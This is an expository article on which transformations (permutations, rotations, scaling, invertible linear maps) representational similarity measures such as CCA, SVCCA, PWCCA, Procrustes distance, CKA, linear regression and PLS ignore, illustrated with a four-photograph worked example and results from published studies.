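# Which transformations should be ignored when neural representations are compared? Procrustes, CKA, linear regression, CCA and partial least squares

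## What does it mean for a similarity measure to ignore a transformation?

A representational similarity measure compares the internal activity of two systems, which may be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. An experimenter presents the same stimuli, such as photographs or film frames, to both systems, records how strongly their units (neurons in a brain or their artificial counterparts in a network) respond, and computes one number for how similar the two sets of responses are. Researchers use these numbers to find out, for example, whether two networks trained from different random initial weights organise their inputs in the same way, or which layer of an image classifier most resembles a given area of visual cortex.

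Five measures, or families of measures, recur in this work. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions in the two representations with the highest correlation. Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two tables of similarities between stimuli, one for each representation. A linear regression score is the share of variance in one representation explained by a linear map fitted from the other. Partial least squares (PLS) relates the two representations through a few directions of high covariance.

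These measures can disagree about the same pair of systems, and much of the disagreement comes from which differences each one ignores. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the methodological debate about similarity measures as a debate about invariance. The reason it gives is that nobody has an external criterion for a good similarity score.

### Two recordings without common units

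Because both systems respond to the same stimuli, their responses can be matched by stimulus, but not by unit. Unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another, one system may have 128 units and the other 512, and firing rates in spikes per second share no scale with the outputs of artificial units. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, show why plain subtraction fails even when the numbers of units are equal. If we shuffle the order of a network's units and subtract the shuffled responses from the original ones, the difference is almost never zero, although only the labels have changed. In an artificial network, we can also move each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, which leaves every output of the network unchanged. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*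 (2026) bases its criterion for invariance on symmetries like this one, which change the hidden coordinates but not the function the model computes.

The recordings go into an activation matrix X, a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, n rows and p columns in all. Y is the corresponding table for the second system. Williams and colleagues, for instance, built 48 such matrices from recordings of 48 regions of the mouse brain, each with 1,600 rows for the frames of a two-minute film clip. (Their 100 columns were principal components, weighted sums of neurons that capture as much variance as possible, rather than single neurons.)

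Each row of the table is a point in activation space, a p-dimensional space with one axis per unit, so the whole matrix is a cloud of n points. Each column is a pattern over the stimuli, made up of one unit's responses to all n of them. Centring subtracts each column's mean from that column, which moves the mean of the cloud to the origin. From here on, X and Y are centred.

The cloud usually spreads further in some directions than in others. A direction is a vector w of p weights with Euclidean length 1, and Xw is the weighted sum of the units' responses, with one entry per stimulus. The variance along w is ‖Xw‖²/n, the mean of the squared entries of Xw. Because n is the same for both systems, we drop it and use the sum of squares ‖Xw‖².

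The singular value decomposition, X = USVᵀ, divides this spread among perpendicular directions in activation space. These directions are the columns of V, beginning with the direction of largest variance. The columns of U are the corresponding patterns over stimuli, each of length 1 and uncorrelated with the others. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and the square of each singular value is the sum of squares along its direction. A representation with singular values 3 and 1 has nine times as much variance along its first direction as along its second.

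Whitening removes those differences in spread by replacing X with X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), which equals UVᵀ. This keeps the patterns over stimuli and sets every singular value to 1. XᵀX must be invertible, so no unit can be an exact weighted sum of the others, and there must be fewer units than stimuli.

### The groups of transformations

Write s(X, Y) for the score. The measure s is invariant to a set of transformations if

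s(XA, YB) = s(X, Y)

for all activation matrices X and Y and all A and B in the set. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, state the definition in this form. A and B are separate choices, so the two systems may undergo different transformations. The equation also has to hold for every pair of representations; a score that happens to stay put for one pair proves nothing. Some measures satisfy it on one side only, so that X can change freely and Y cannot.

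The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) identifies six kinds of transformation that cover most of the literature.

- A permutation, X → XP, reorders the columns. Distances and angles between stimuli stay the same, and so does the response pattern of each single unit.
- An orthogonal transformation, X → XQ with QᵀQ = I, rotates or reflects the cloud of points. Distances and angles between stimuli stay the same. Single units do not survive, because each new column is a mixture of old ones.
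- Isotropic scaling, X → aX with a > 0, multiplies everything by one number. Angles stay the same, all distances grow by the same factor, and so the ratio of any two distances stays the same too.
- An invertible linear transformation, X → XA, is any mixing of the units that another matrix can undo. It may stretch some directions and squeeze others, so in general neither distances nor angles survive.
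- A translation adds the same vector to every row. Distances between stimuli stay the same. Angles measured from the origin change.
- An affine transformation is an invertible linear transformation followed by a translation.

An invertible linear transformation A preserves the subspace spanned by the columns of X, which is the set of all patterns over stimuli that some weighted sum of units can produce. If weights w produce a pattern from X, then weights A⁻¹w produce the same pattern from XA, since (XA)(A⁻¹w) = Xw. The new weights may have to be much larger or smaller than the old ones.

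The matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of stimuli. An orthogonal transformation Q leaves this matrix unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, if two representations with the same number of units have the same matrix of inner products, some orthogonal transformation maps one to the other. A measure that ignores orthogonal transformations can therefore depend only on the two representations' inner-product matrices.

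Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear one, and every invertible linear one is affine. Isotropic scaling is also an invertible linear transformation, but not an orthogonal one, since orthogonal transformations preserve the size of the cloud. Only the affine set includes translations. Subtracting the column means removes them, so an affine transformation of the raw recordings becomes a linear transformation of the centred ones.

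Each of these sets is a mathematical group, meaning that it contains the transformation that does nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of applying any two members in succession. Invariances automatically have this structure. For example, if neither A nor B ever changes the score, then A followed by B cannot change it either.

Because electrodes differ in sensitivity, someone might want a measure that ignores the gain of each unit as well as orthogonal transformations such as rotations. Kornblith and colleagues point out that such a measure ignores every invertible linear transformation. By the singular value decomposition, any invertible matrix is an orthogonal transformation, followed by a separate stretching of each axis, followed by another orthogonal transformation. A measure that ignores each of these steps also ignores their combination, so it can't be a compromise between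 the two groups.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that ignores orthogonal transformations will also ignore all invertible linear ones if the matrices are whitened first. Whitening turns the columns of each matrix into uncorrelated patterns of length 1. For any invertible A, the whitened versions of X and XA span the same subspace, so they differ by at most an orthogonal transformation, which the measure already ignores.

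The larger the group of ignored transformations, the fewer distinctions the measure can draw. Klabunde and colleagues argue that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the researcher regards two representations as equivalent. If the group is too small, the measure counts a reordering of units as a difference, and if it is too large, the measure misses differences that matter. The right group therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), for instance, uses measures invariant to linear transformations because it studies identifiability, the question of how far a model's output probabilities determine its internal representation. It adds that these need not be the right measures in general.

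### An unchanged score and a perfect score

Authors often describe measures by the map they fit. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), a comparison of models and brain regions, orders several measures by the flexibility of the mapping they permit, from matching single units through rigid rotation to looser linear maps. That is a useful ordering, but the flexibility of the fitted map does not settle the invariance of the score. Two properties need separating:

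(a) The score never changes when the transformation acts on either representation, whatever the pair.

(b) Two representations get a perfect score whenever the transformation turns one into the other.

Property (a) implies (b) for any measure that gives a perfect score when a representation is compared with itself. If Y = XA, then s(X, Y) = s(X, XA) = s(X, X) by invariance, and s(X, X) is perfect by assumption. The same argument holds for a distance, where the perfect score is zero.

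The converse is false, as linear regression shows. When we predict Y from X and Y = XA for some invertible A, the regression finds A and explains all the variance, so property (b) holds for the whole group of invertible linear transformations. But if Y has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and X explains all of the first unit's variance and none of the second's, the score is 1/2. Multiplying the first unit by 3 is an invertible linear transformation of Y, and it raises that unit's share of the total variance to nine tenths. The score therefore rises to 0.9, even though X still explains all of the first unit's variance and none of the second's.

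Projection-weighted CCA fails in a similar way. It is a variant of CCA that averages the canonical correlations, which are the correlations between the paired directions that CCA finds, with unequal weights. If an invertible linear map relates X and Y, all the canonical correlations equal 1, and so does any weighted average of them. For other pairs, the average depends on the weights, which are computed from sums of absolute values over the individual columns of X. Rotating X generally changes those sums. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list the measure as invariant to neither invertible linear nor orthogonal transformations. Klabunde and colleagues list it as not invariant even to permutations, which seems too strict, because reordering the columns only reorders the terms of each sum.

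We therefore learn little from perfect scores about how a measure behaves in practice. Real pairs of networks or brains are almost never exact transformations of each other, and for pairs that aren't, only property (a) guarantees that a transformation won't change the score.

### Four stimuli and two systems

A small example makes the difference between the groups concrete. Take four photographs: a dog by day, a dog by night, a car by day and a car by night. Two patterns over these stimuli are

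u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2.

The vector u₁ separates dogs from cars, and u₂ separates day from night. Both have mean zero and length 1, and they are uncorrelated. Systems X and Y each have two units. The units' responses are 3u₁ and u₂ in X, and u₁ and 2u₂ in Y.

| Stimulus | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dog, day | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
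| 2. Dog, night | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3. Car, day | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4. Car, night | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The two systems carry the same two signals, the kind of object and the lighting, but with different variances. The sum of squares is 9 for the object and 1 for the lighting in X, and 1 for the object and 4 for the lighting in Y.

An invertible linear map relates X and Y. Dividing the first unit of X by 3 and doubling the second gives Y, so Y = XA, where A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1/3 and 2. Its inverse is diagonal with entries 3 and 1/2. Whitening turns both X and Y into the same matrix, with columns u₁ and u₂.

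No rotation or reflection will do the same, because orthogonal transformations preserve distances, and the distance between the two dogs (stimuli 1 and 2) is 1 in X but 2 in Y. Adding isotropic scaling does not help, because scaling preserves the ratios of distances and these differ too. The distance from the dog by day to the car by day is 3 in X and 1 in Y, so the nearest neighbour of the dog by day is the dog by night in X but the car by day in Y. The singular values also show the mismatch, since they are 3 and 1 for X and 2 and 1 for Y, and no common factor turns one pair into the other.

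*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) studies measures that depend only on the rank order of similarities. These measures ignore translation, isotropic scaling and orthogonal transformations. The paper uses a counterexample to prove that they do not ignore all invertible linear maps. It gives a map that stretches some directions more than others and so reverses the order of two similarities.

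Whether X and Y are alike depends on what is being compared. They contain the same signals, but they differ in which stimuli are close together, about as clearly as two systems with the same signals can.

### What the five measures ignore

Published descriptions of the measures do not always agree, and distinguishing an unchanged score from a perfect score resolves some of the conflict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes linear regression as invariant to invertible linear transformations because it finds the best linear mapping. Klabunde and colleagues, who require invariance on both sides, list it as invariant only to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. Kornblith and colleagues describe it as invariant to invertible linear transformations of the predictor but not of the target, which is exactly right. Finding the best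 linear mapping guarantees only that two representations related by such a transformation get a perfect score, not that other pairs keep the same score when either side is transformed.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also groups CCA with measures that are typically invariant to rotation and isotropic scaling. The usual CCA score, the mean of the canonical correlations, has a broader invariance. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) notes that it is invariant to any invertible linear transformation.

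The discrepancies for Procrustes distance come from preprocessing. Klabunde and colleagues list the raw distance as sensitive to translation and scaling. Williams and colleagues remove the sensitivity to translation by centring the columns first, and in one version they also remove the sensitivity to scaling by dividing each matrix by its overall size.

PLS appears in neither overview, and its invariances depend on how many components the analyst keeps. *Towards a power analysis for PLS-based methods* (2024) states that PLS regression with the maximum number of components solves the ordinary least-squares problem, so it then has the same invariances as linear regression. With fewer components, the result depends on the variance along each of the predictor's directions, so PLS is no longer invariant to all invertible linear transformations of the predictor.

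The table assumes centred columns, so all five measures ignore translations. For regression and PLS, X is the predictor and Y the target.

| Measure | Orthogonal transformation | Isotropic scaling | Any invertible linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean canonical correlation) | Ignored on both sides | Ignored on both sides | Ignored on both sides |
| Procrustes distance | Ignored on both sides | Ignored only after scaling both matrices to the same overall size | Not ignored |
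| Linear CKA | Ignored on both sides | Ignored on both sides | Not ignored |
| Linear regression score, without a penalty on the weights | Ignored on both sides | Ignored on both sides | Ignored for the predictor X, not for the target Y |
| PLS regression score | Ignored on both sides | Ignored on both sides | Not ignored with few components; with the maximum number, ignored for X only |

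## Are two representations the same if an invertible linear map relates them?

CCA treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear map relates them. It gives systems X and Y from the four-photograph example its highest possible score, although X varies mostly with the object and Y mostly with the lighting. To decide whether it should, we need to know how CCA computes the score and whether unequal stretching affects a network.

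### From two activation matrices to one score

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units of X and a weighted sum of the units of Y that correlate as highly as possible over the stimuli. For weight vectors w and v, the correlation is

ρ = (Xw)ᵀ(Yv) / (‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖).

It then looks for a second pair with the next highest correlation, where each new weighted sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same system, and it continues until the smaller system has no directions left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out a procedure that finds all the pairs at once:

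1. Whiten both matrices, which gives Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).
2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix of the whitened representations, Q_XᵀQ_Y.
3. Take its singular values. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, all between 0 and 1.

The procedure works because whitening removes the denominator from the problem. If we write w = (XᵀX)^(−1/2)a, then ‖Xw‖ = ‖a‖, and the same substitution works for Y with a vector b. We then need to maximise aᵀQ_XᵀQ_Yb over unit vectors a and b, and the singular value decomposition solves this problem.

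Kornblith and colleagues summarize the correlations with two alternative scores, the mean correlation, Σρᵢ/p₁, and the mean squared correlation, Σρᵢ²/p₁, where p₁ is the number of units in the smaller system. Squaring lowers the contribution of correlations between 0 and 1 and leaves those at 0 or 1 unchanged.

Both summaries are invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because replacing X with XA only rotates or reflects the whitened matrix and so leaves the singular values in step 3 unchanged.

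In the example, X and Y have the same whitened matrix, so the product in step 2 is the identity matrix, and both canonical correlations and both summaries equal 1. A third system, Z, gives a less perfect match. Let u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, a pattern uncorrelated with the other two, and let the two units of Z respond with u₁ and 0.6u₂ + 0.8u₃. The canonical correlations between X and Z are 1 and 0.6, so the mean correlation is 0.8 and the mean squared correlation is 0.68. Both values are the same for Y and Z, because the calculation does not depend on the sums of squares along the directions of X and Y.

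### Two attempts to discount small directions

CCA ignores variance, so a direction with a millionth of the total variance counts as much as the largest one. In recordings of neural networks, many of the small directions are mostly noise. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three representations. The first has 50 dimensions. The second and third each have 200, of which 50 match the first. The other 150 are noise in the second representation and useful in the third. CCA produces the same correlations whether the first is compared with the second or the third, although the first captures everything of value in the second and only part of what is useful in the third.

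Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), takes the singular value decomposition of each matrix, keeps the largest directions that together account for 99% of the variance, and applies CCA to those directions. (Their detailed formula sums the singular values rather than their squares, which tends to keep more directions.) In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 25 of the directions SVCCA found in a layer gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 of the layer's units.

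But the first step depends on the variances, so SVCCA loses CCA's invariance. Suppose we keep only enough directions to reach 80% of the variance in the example. X keeps u₁, which has 90% of its variance, and Y keeps u₂, which has 80%. These are uncorrelated, so the score is 0, although CCA gives the same pair a score of 1. With a threshold of 99%, X and Y each keep both directions and the score returns to 1. Kornblith and colleagues list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear transformations only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their own networks. Batch normalisation recentres and rescales each unit separately, and the rescaling changed which directions made up the 99%, so the normalised layers scored slightly below 1 against the layers feeding into them.

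Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives them unequal weights. Morcos and colleagues developed it after comparing layers during training with their final state. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had settled, and they took the corresponding directions to be noise that the network doesn't need. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical pattern of X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ the response pattern of unit j. The score is

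Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|.

For X and Z, the canonical patterns of X are u₁ and u₂. The units of X respond with 3u₁ and u₂, so the weights are 3 and 1, and the score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.6)/4 = 0.9. If we divide the first unit of X by 3, which is an invertible linear transformation, both weights become 1 and the score falls to 0.8, although the canonical correlations stay the same. Transforming Z would not change the score, because the weights come from X alone.

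Rotations can change the weights too, because the formula sums absolute values. If a canonical pattern matches the response of one of two units, the units' contributions are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each unit contributes about 0.71, and the sum is about 1.41. The score stays the same only if all the weights happen to change by the same factor. If the formula summed squares instead, the sum would be 1 before and after the rotation.

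The fall from 0.9 to 0.8 shows that PWCCA is not invariant to every invertible linear map. Unlike Kornblith and colleagues, Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, treats it as invariant because it averages the same canonical correlations as CCA. Armenta applies this to pairs in which one representation is a rescaled copy of the other, and such pairs do get a perfect score.

### The next layer can undo the map

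The main argument for ignoring all invertible linear transformations is that the next layer's weights can compensate for them. A fully connected layer computes σ(XW + β), where X holds the input activations, W the weights and β the biases, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the layer's output stays the same because (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW. Nothing downstream changes either, so it seems natural for a measure to ignore the transformation.

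Kornblith et al. and Klabunde et al. both attribute this argument to *SVCCA*, but in that paper Raghu et al. mostly defend the invariance by saying that it allows comparisons between networks whose units have no natural correspondence. Morcos et al. come closer to the argument about the next layer when they call CCA especially suitable for networks because an affine transformation typically follows each layer.

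In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by an invertible matrix, and the classifier's weights by its inverse. The predictions stayed the same for every image, but the cosine similarity between pairs of images shifted by 0.05 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list), or between eight and nine neighbours in common. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, cosine similarity shifted by 0.13 on average. Cain concludes that researchers should rely on quantities that no invertible map changes, or choose their coordinates explicitly, for example by whitening.

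The experiment confirms the algebra, but because Cain chose the matrix, it doesn't show whether two independently trained networks differ in this way. Morcos and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with a fixed random relabelling, which a network can only memorise. Measured by PWCCA, the later layers of the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than those of the memorising networks were. Cosine and Euclidean distance didn't show this difference, which Morcos and colleagues attribute to each network having learned a different linear transform of a similar solution. But those two distances change even when the units are reordered, so their failure shows only that the comparison needs some invariance. A measure that ignores only rotations might have done just as well.

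### What a model's outputs determine

A second argument comes from identifiability theory. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign probabilities to outputs y, such as class labels or next words, by the formula

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)).

Here f(x) is the representation of the input x, and g(y) is a learned vector for the output y. f(x) is a vector of M numbers and corresponds to one row of an activation matrix. The family includes standard classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, where f(x) is the last representation before the output.

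Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′, produces exactly the same probabilities. Take any two outputs a and b. In the ratio of their probabilities the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x).

We collect M such pairs of outputs and put the difference vectors into the columns of two square matrices, L and L′. The M equations together give Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), with the same matrix for every input. Two models of this kind with identical outputs therefore have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. Conversely, we can apply any invertible linear map to f and keep the outputs the same by changing g to compensate.

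The proof needs M linearly independent differences between output vectors, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, and this requires at least M + 1 outputs. Language models easily have enough outputs, but many image classifiers don't. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The widely used image classifier ResNet-152 has 1,000 classes and 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, so at least 1,049 directions of that layer have no influence on its outputs. Two such networks could agree in every output while differing arbitrarily along those directions. The theorem covers only the last representation, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* describes identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

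Trained models never have exactly equal outputs. Roeder and colleagues report that representations approach equality up to a linear map as the dataset and the network grow, but the 2025 paper proves that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee nearly equivalent representations. It constructs two models in which the inputs form one cluster per label, but the clusters are arranged differently in the second model and so have different neighbours. Each input remains closest to the output vector of its own label. As the output vectors grow longer, both models put almost all the probability on that label, and their distributions converge. When the length rose from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

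The proof by Roeder and colleagues shows why this can happen. It uses the log ratios between the probabilities of all the outputs, including very improbable ones. Those ratios still differ between the two models, but the differences barely affect the divergence because it weights each output by its probability. The 2025 paper also proves that a distance that gives improbable outputs substantial weight does limit how dissimilar the representations can be, although its CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the limit to rule anything out.

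Two of those CIFAR-10 models, with only two dimensions in the last representation, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in the other. This pair is weaker evidence than the construction because the models' outputs also differed, with a divergence above 1.1, despite the similar losses.

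If no linear map relates two representations, then no rotation does either, and a low CCA score is correct. The results therefore do not count against CCA as a measure, but they show that good agreement in the outputs does not imply a high score.

### What a nonlinearity leaves of the symmetry

The first argument is incomplete for hidden layers. The next layer can undo the map A, but the network must first produce XA, and the nonlinearity often prevents this. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activations in X are then never negative, but XA generally contains negative entries, so no incoming weights can produce it.

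Let zᵢ be the input to unit i before the ReLU, and suppose these inputs can take any values. A new unit must equal both a weighted sum of the old activations, Σ aᵢ ReLU(zᵢ), and the ReLU of some weighted sum of the inputs, Σ bᵢzᵢ. Setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 gives aᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ). Setting it to −1 instead gives 0 = ReLU(−bᵢ), so bᵢ can't be negative and aᵢ = bᵢ. If two of the weights, a₁ and a₂, were positive, then setting z₁ = 1, z₂ = −1 and the rest to 0 would make the first expression a₁ and the second ReLU(a₁ − a₂), which is smaller. So in the maps that remain, each new unit is a positive multiple of a single old one.

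The exact symmetries of a hidden ReLU layer are therefore permutations of the units and positive rescalings of each unit. Armenta reports that Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that, for ReLU networks whose layers never get wider, these are the only weight changes that preserve the function. But in a layer without an activation function, the incoming weights can absorb A and the outgoing weights A⁻¹, so every invertible linear map is an exact symmetry.

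CCA thus ignores many more transformations than the function of a ReLU network requires. Measures that ignore only orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling have the opposite problem, because they are sensitive to the rescaling of single units, which does not change the function. A measure that ignored both rotations and rescalings of single units would have the full invariance of CCA, as with the electrode gains.

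Armenta tested how much this matters in practice on three image classifiers: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. All three were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Armenta made 50 rescaled copies of each network by multiplying every unit by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusting the later weights to compensate, then compared the last hidden layer of each copy with the original's on 25,000 images. All eight measures that returned a value showed some difference. Linear CKA, in a version corrected for sampling bias, averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 instead of 1, and RSA between 0.84 and 0.96. Procrustes distance was between 23% and 30% of its maximum possible value.

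Only six of the eight measures are distinct measures of the representation. Of the other two, one compared outputs rather than activations and correctly stayed near zero, and the other was a mathematical conversion of CKA. CCA was not among the eight, but Armenta tested it separately on artificial data. Under the same kind of rescaling, the mean canonical correlation was 1 up to rounding error, while SVCCA gave 0.97 to 0.99.

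The rescalings were also severe, since a factor near zero almost eliminates a unit's output. CKA still scored the rescaled copies far higher than pairs of different networks. Its scores were 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures and at most 0.06 between a trained network and an untrained one. The error is small compared with the differences that researchers usually want to detect.

### As many units as stimuli

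Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure invariant to invertible linear transformations can't distinguish between full-rank representations when there are at least as many units as examples. Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, with a row for each example and a column for each unit, so p ≥ n. If a measure s is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

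To prove it, we first extend X to an invertible square matrix X⁺. The rows of X are n linearly independent vectors in p dimensions, so we can add p − n independent rows perpendicular to them. We extend Y to Y⁺ in the same way. The matrix A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is then invertible, and X⁺A = Y⁺. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centring lowers the threshold by one. Each column of a centred matrix sums to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others and the rank is at most n − 1. For two centred matrices X and Y of rank n − 1, we can repeat the proof with their first n − 1 rows to get an A that maps these rows of X to those of Y. The same A also maps the last row correctly, because in both matrices it is minus the sum of the others. So when p ≥ n − 1, all centred representations with the maximum rank of n − 1 receive the same score.

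With four photographs, three units are therefore too many. If we give three units random responses, weighted sums of them can almost always produce every pattern with mean zero over the four photographs. Any other such system can produce the same patterns, so all three canonical correlations equal 1 even though both systems are pure noise.

Even below the threshold, some correlations can be guaranteed to be perfect. Two subspaces of dimensions p₁ and p₂ in the (n − 1)-dimensional space of centred patterns must share at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension contributes a correlation of 1. Two systems with 600 units each, compared on 1,001 stimuli, therefore have at least 200 perfect correlations whatever they represent. Their mean correlation is at least one third, and chance correlations push it higher.

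Summarizing the correlations differently can't solve this, because the theorem covers every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps. The obvious solution is to use more stimuli. Armenta's comparison had 25,000 images for at most 2,048 units, far from the threshold. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position of an image, so Raghu and colleagues treat each position as an extra row when they compare the same layer in two networks. Morcos and colleagues average over positions, which reduces the number of columns. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers have more units than the training set has examples, and it would be odd for a similarity measure to need more data than the network did. The number of stimuli is even more limited in brain recordings. Discarding low-variance directions, as SVCCA does, avoids the threshold by reducing the number of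 columns, but it makes the result depend on variance again.

### Training is sensitive to stretching

For Kornblith and colleagues, a deeper objection than the shortage of stimuli is that stretching a representation unequally changes how a network learns. In the simplest case, gradient descent trains a linear readout with weights w to produce a target pattern t from X by reducing ½‖Xw − t‖² in small steps of size η. Each step multiplies the prediction error by I − ηXXᵀ. The error along the i-th left singular vector of X, with singular value sᵢ, is therefore multiplied by 1 − ηsᵢ² per step, so it shrinks fastest along the directions of largest variance.

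In the example, with η = 0.1, five steps on X reduce the error about the object to a hundred-thousandth of its initial size but leave 59% of the error about the lighting. Five steps on Y leave 59% of the error about the object and 8% of the error about the lighting. If we stop early, a learner trained on X can tell dogs from cars and one trained on Y can tell day from night. CCA still gives X and Y a perfect score. A rotation would not affect either learner, because it leaves XXᵀ unchanged.

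One reply is that this concerns a learner we have yet to train, while the original argument concerned a finished network whose later weights already compensate for the stretching. The reply is correct if we ask only what function the network computes, because a finished network's outputs don't depend on A if the next layer contains A⁻¹. Positive rescalings of ReLU units also preserve the function exactly but change how any further training proceeds.

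The reply is less convincing against the empirical half of the objection. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights developed similar large principal components. If the scale of each direction were an arbitrary choice of coordinates, there would be no reason for separate training runs to produce similar scales. This finding is compatible with identifiability theory, which establishes that the outputs don't determine the scale, because Kornblith and colleagues observed which scales training produces. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* discusses the objection but doesn't try to refute it. It says that the best measure remains an open question and that different approaches serve different goals.

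Because CCA discards scale, it cannot distinguish two networks that agree only in their large components from two that agree only in their small ones, and it rarely identifies corresponding layers in convolutional networks. Kornblith and colleagues also studied Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, comparing layers before and after a step that multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. The CCA scores were identical before and after this step, but the CKA scores after it were consistently higher between attention layers than between attention and feed-forward layers across ten training runs.

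## Why do Procrustes and CKA ignore rotations but not stretching?

CCA discards the variance of each direction and needs more stimuli than units. Procrustes distance and CKA have neither problem, because they ignore only rotations, reflections and, in most versions, isotropic scaling. The case for ignoring only these transformations rests partly on how networks train and partly on an exact symmetry of transformers.

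### Rotations and gradient descent

A rotation preserves every distance between stimuli and doesn't affect a linear readout trained by gradient descent. Kornblith and colleagues extend the second point to neural networks with suitably random initial weights. Suppose a layer receives XA instead of X and multiplies it by weights W. Its effective weights on the original X are B = AW. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to B, the gradient with respect to W is AᵀG. A step of size η therefore changes W by −ηAᵀG and B by −ηAAᵀG.

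When A is orthogonal, AAᵀ = I, so B takes the same step it would have taken without the transformation. If the initial weights are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so training on XA produces the same distribution of runs as training on X. An unequal stretch makes the network learn some directions faster than others, as with the learners trained on X and Y in the four-photograph example.

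This argument holds for plain gradient descent but not for optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each weight and so depends on the choice of axes.

The large principal components that recur across training runs contribute most to the distances between stimuli, so the distances recur too. To see how much two networks share, Kornblith and colleagues took the eigenvectors of XXᵀ from one network and multiplied them by YYᵀ from the other. An eigenvector keeps its direction, and is scaled by the same factor as under XXᵀ, only if the second network has the same pattern with the same variance. This was roughly true of only the largest eigenvectors. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, about ten directions matched, as many as there were classes. Distances in a network's activation space are also useful in practice, for example in style transfer, which repaints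 one image in the manner of another.

If rotations account for much of the difference between networks, rotating their representations should align them. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, call orthogonal invariance a "principled middle ground" and use it to align collections of models. They rotate each model's representations to fit the average across all the models, recompute the average, and repeat. They then test the alignment on new images by checking whether an image's representation in one model is closest to that of the same image in another. With 5,000 images to choose from, the closest match was correct 64% to 87% of the time for 21 image classifiers, compared with 0.02% by chance. For language models and 300 new stimuli, the range was 55% to 97%.

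However, the match was far from complete. After alignment, the coordinates of the image classifiers had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.53 with those of the other models. Finding the nearest neighbour among thousands of images requires much less agreement than having the same geometry. The experiment also doesn't show whether allowing stretching as well as rotation would have improved the fit.

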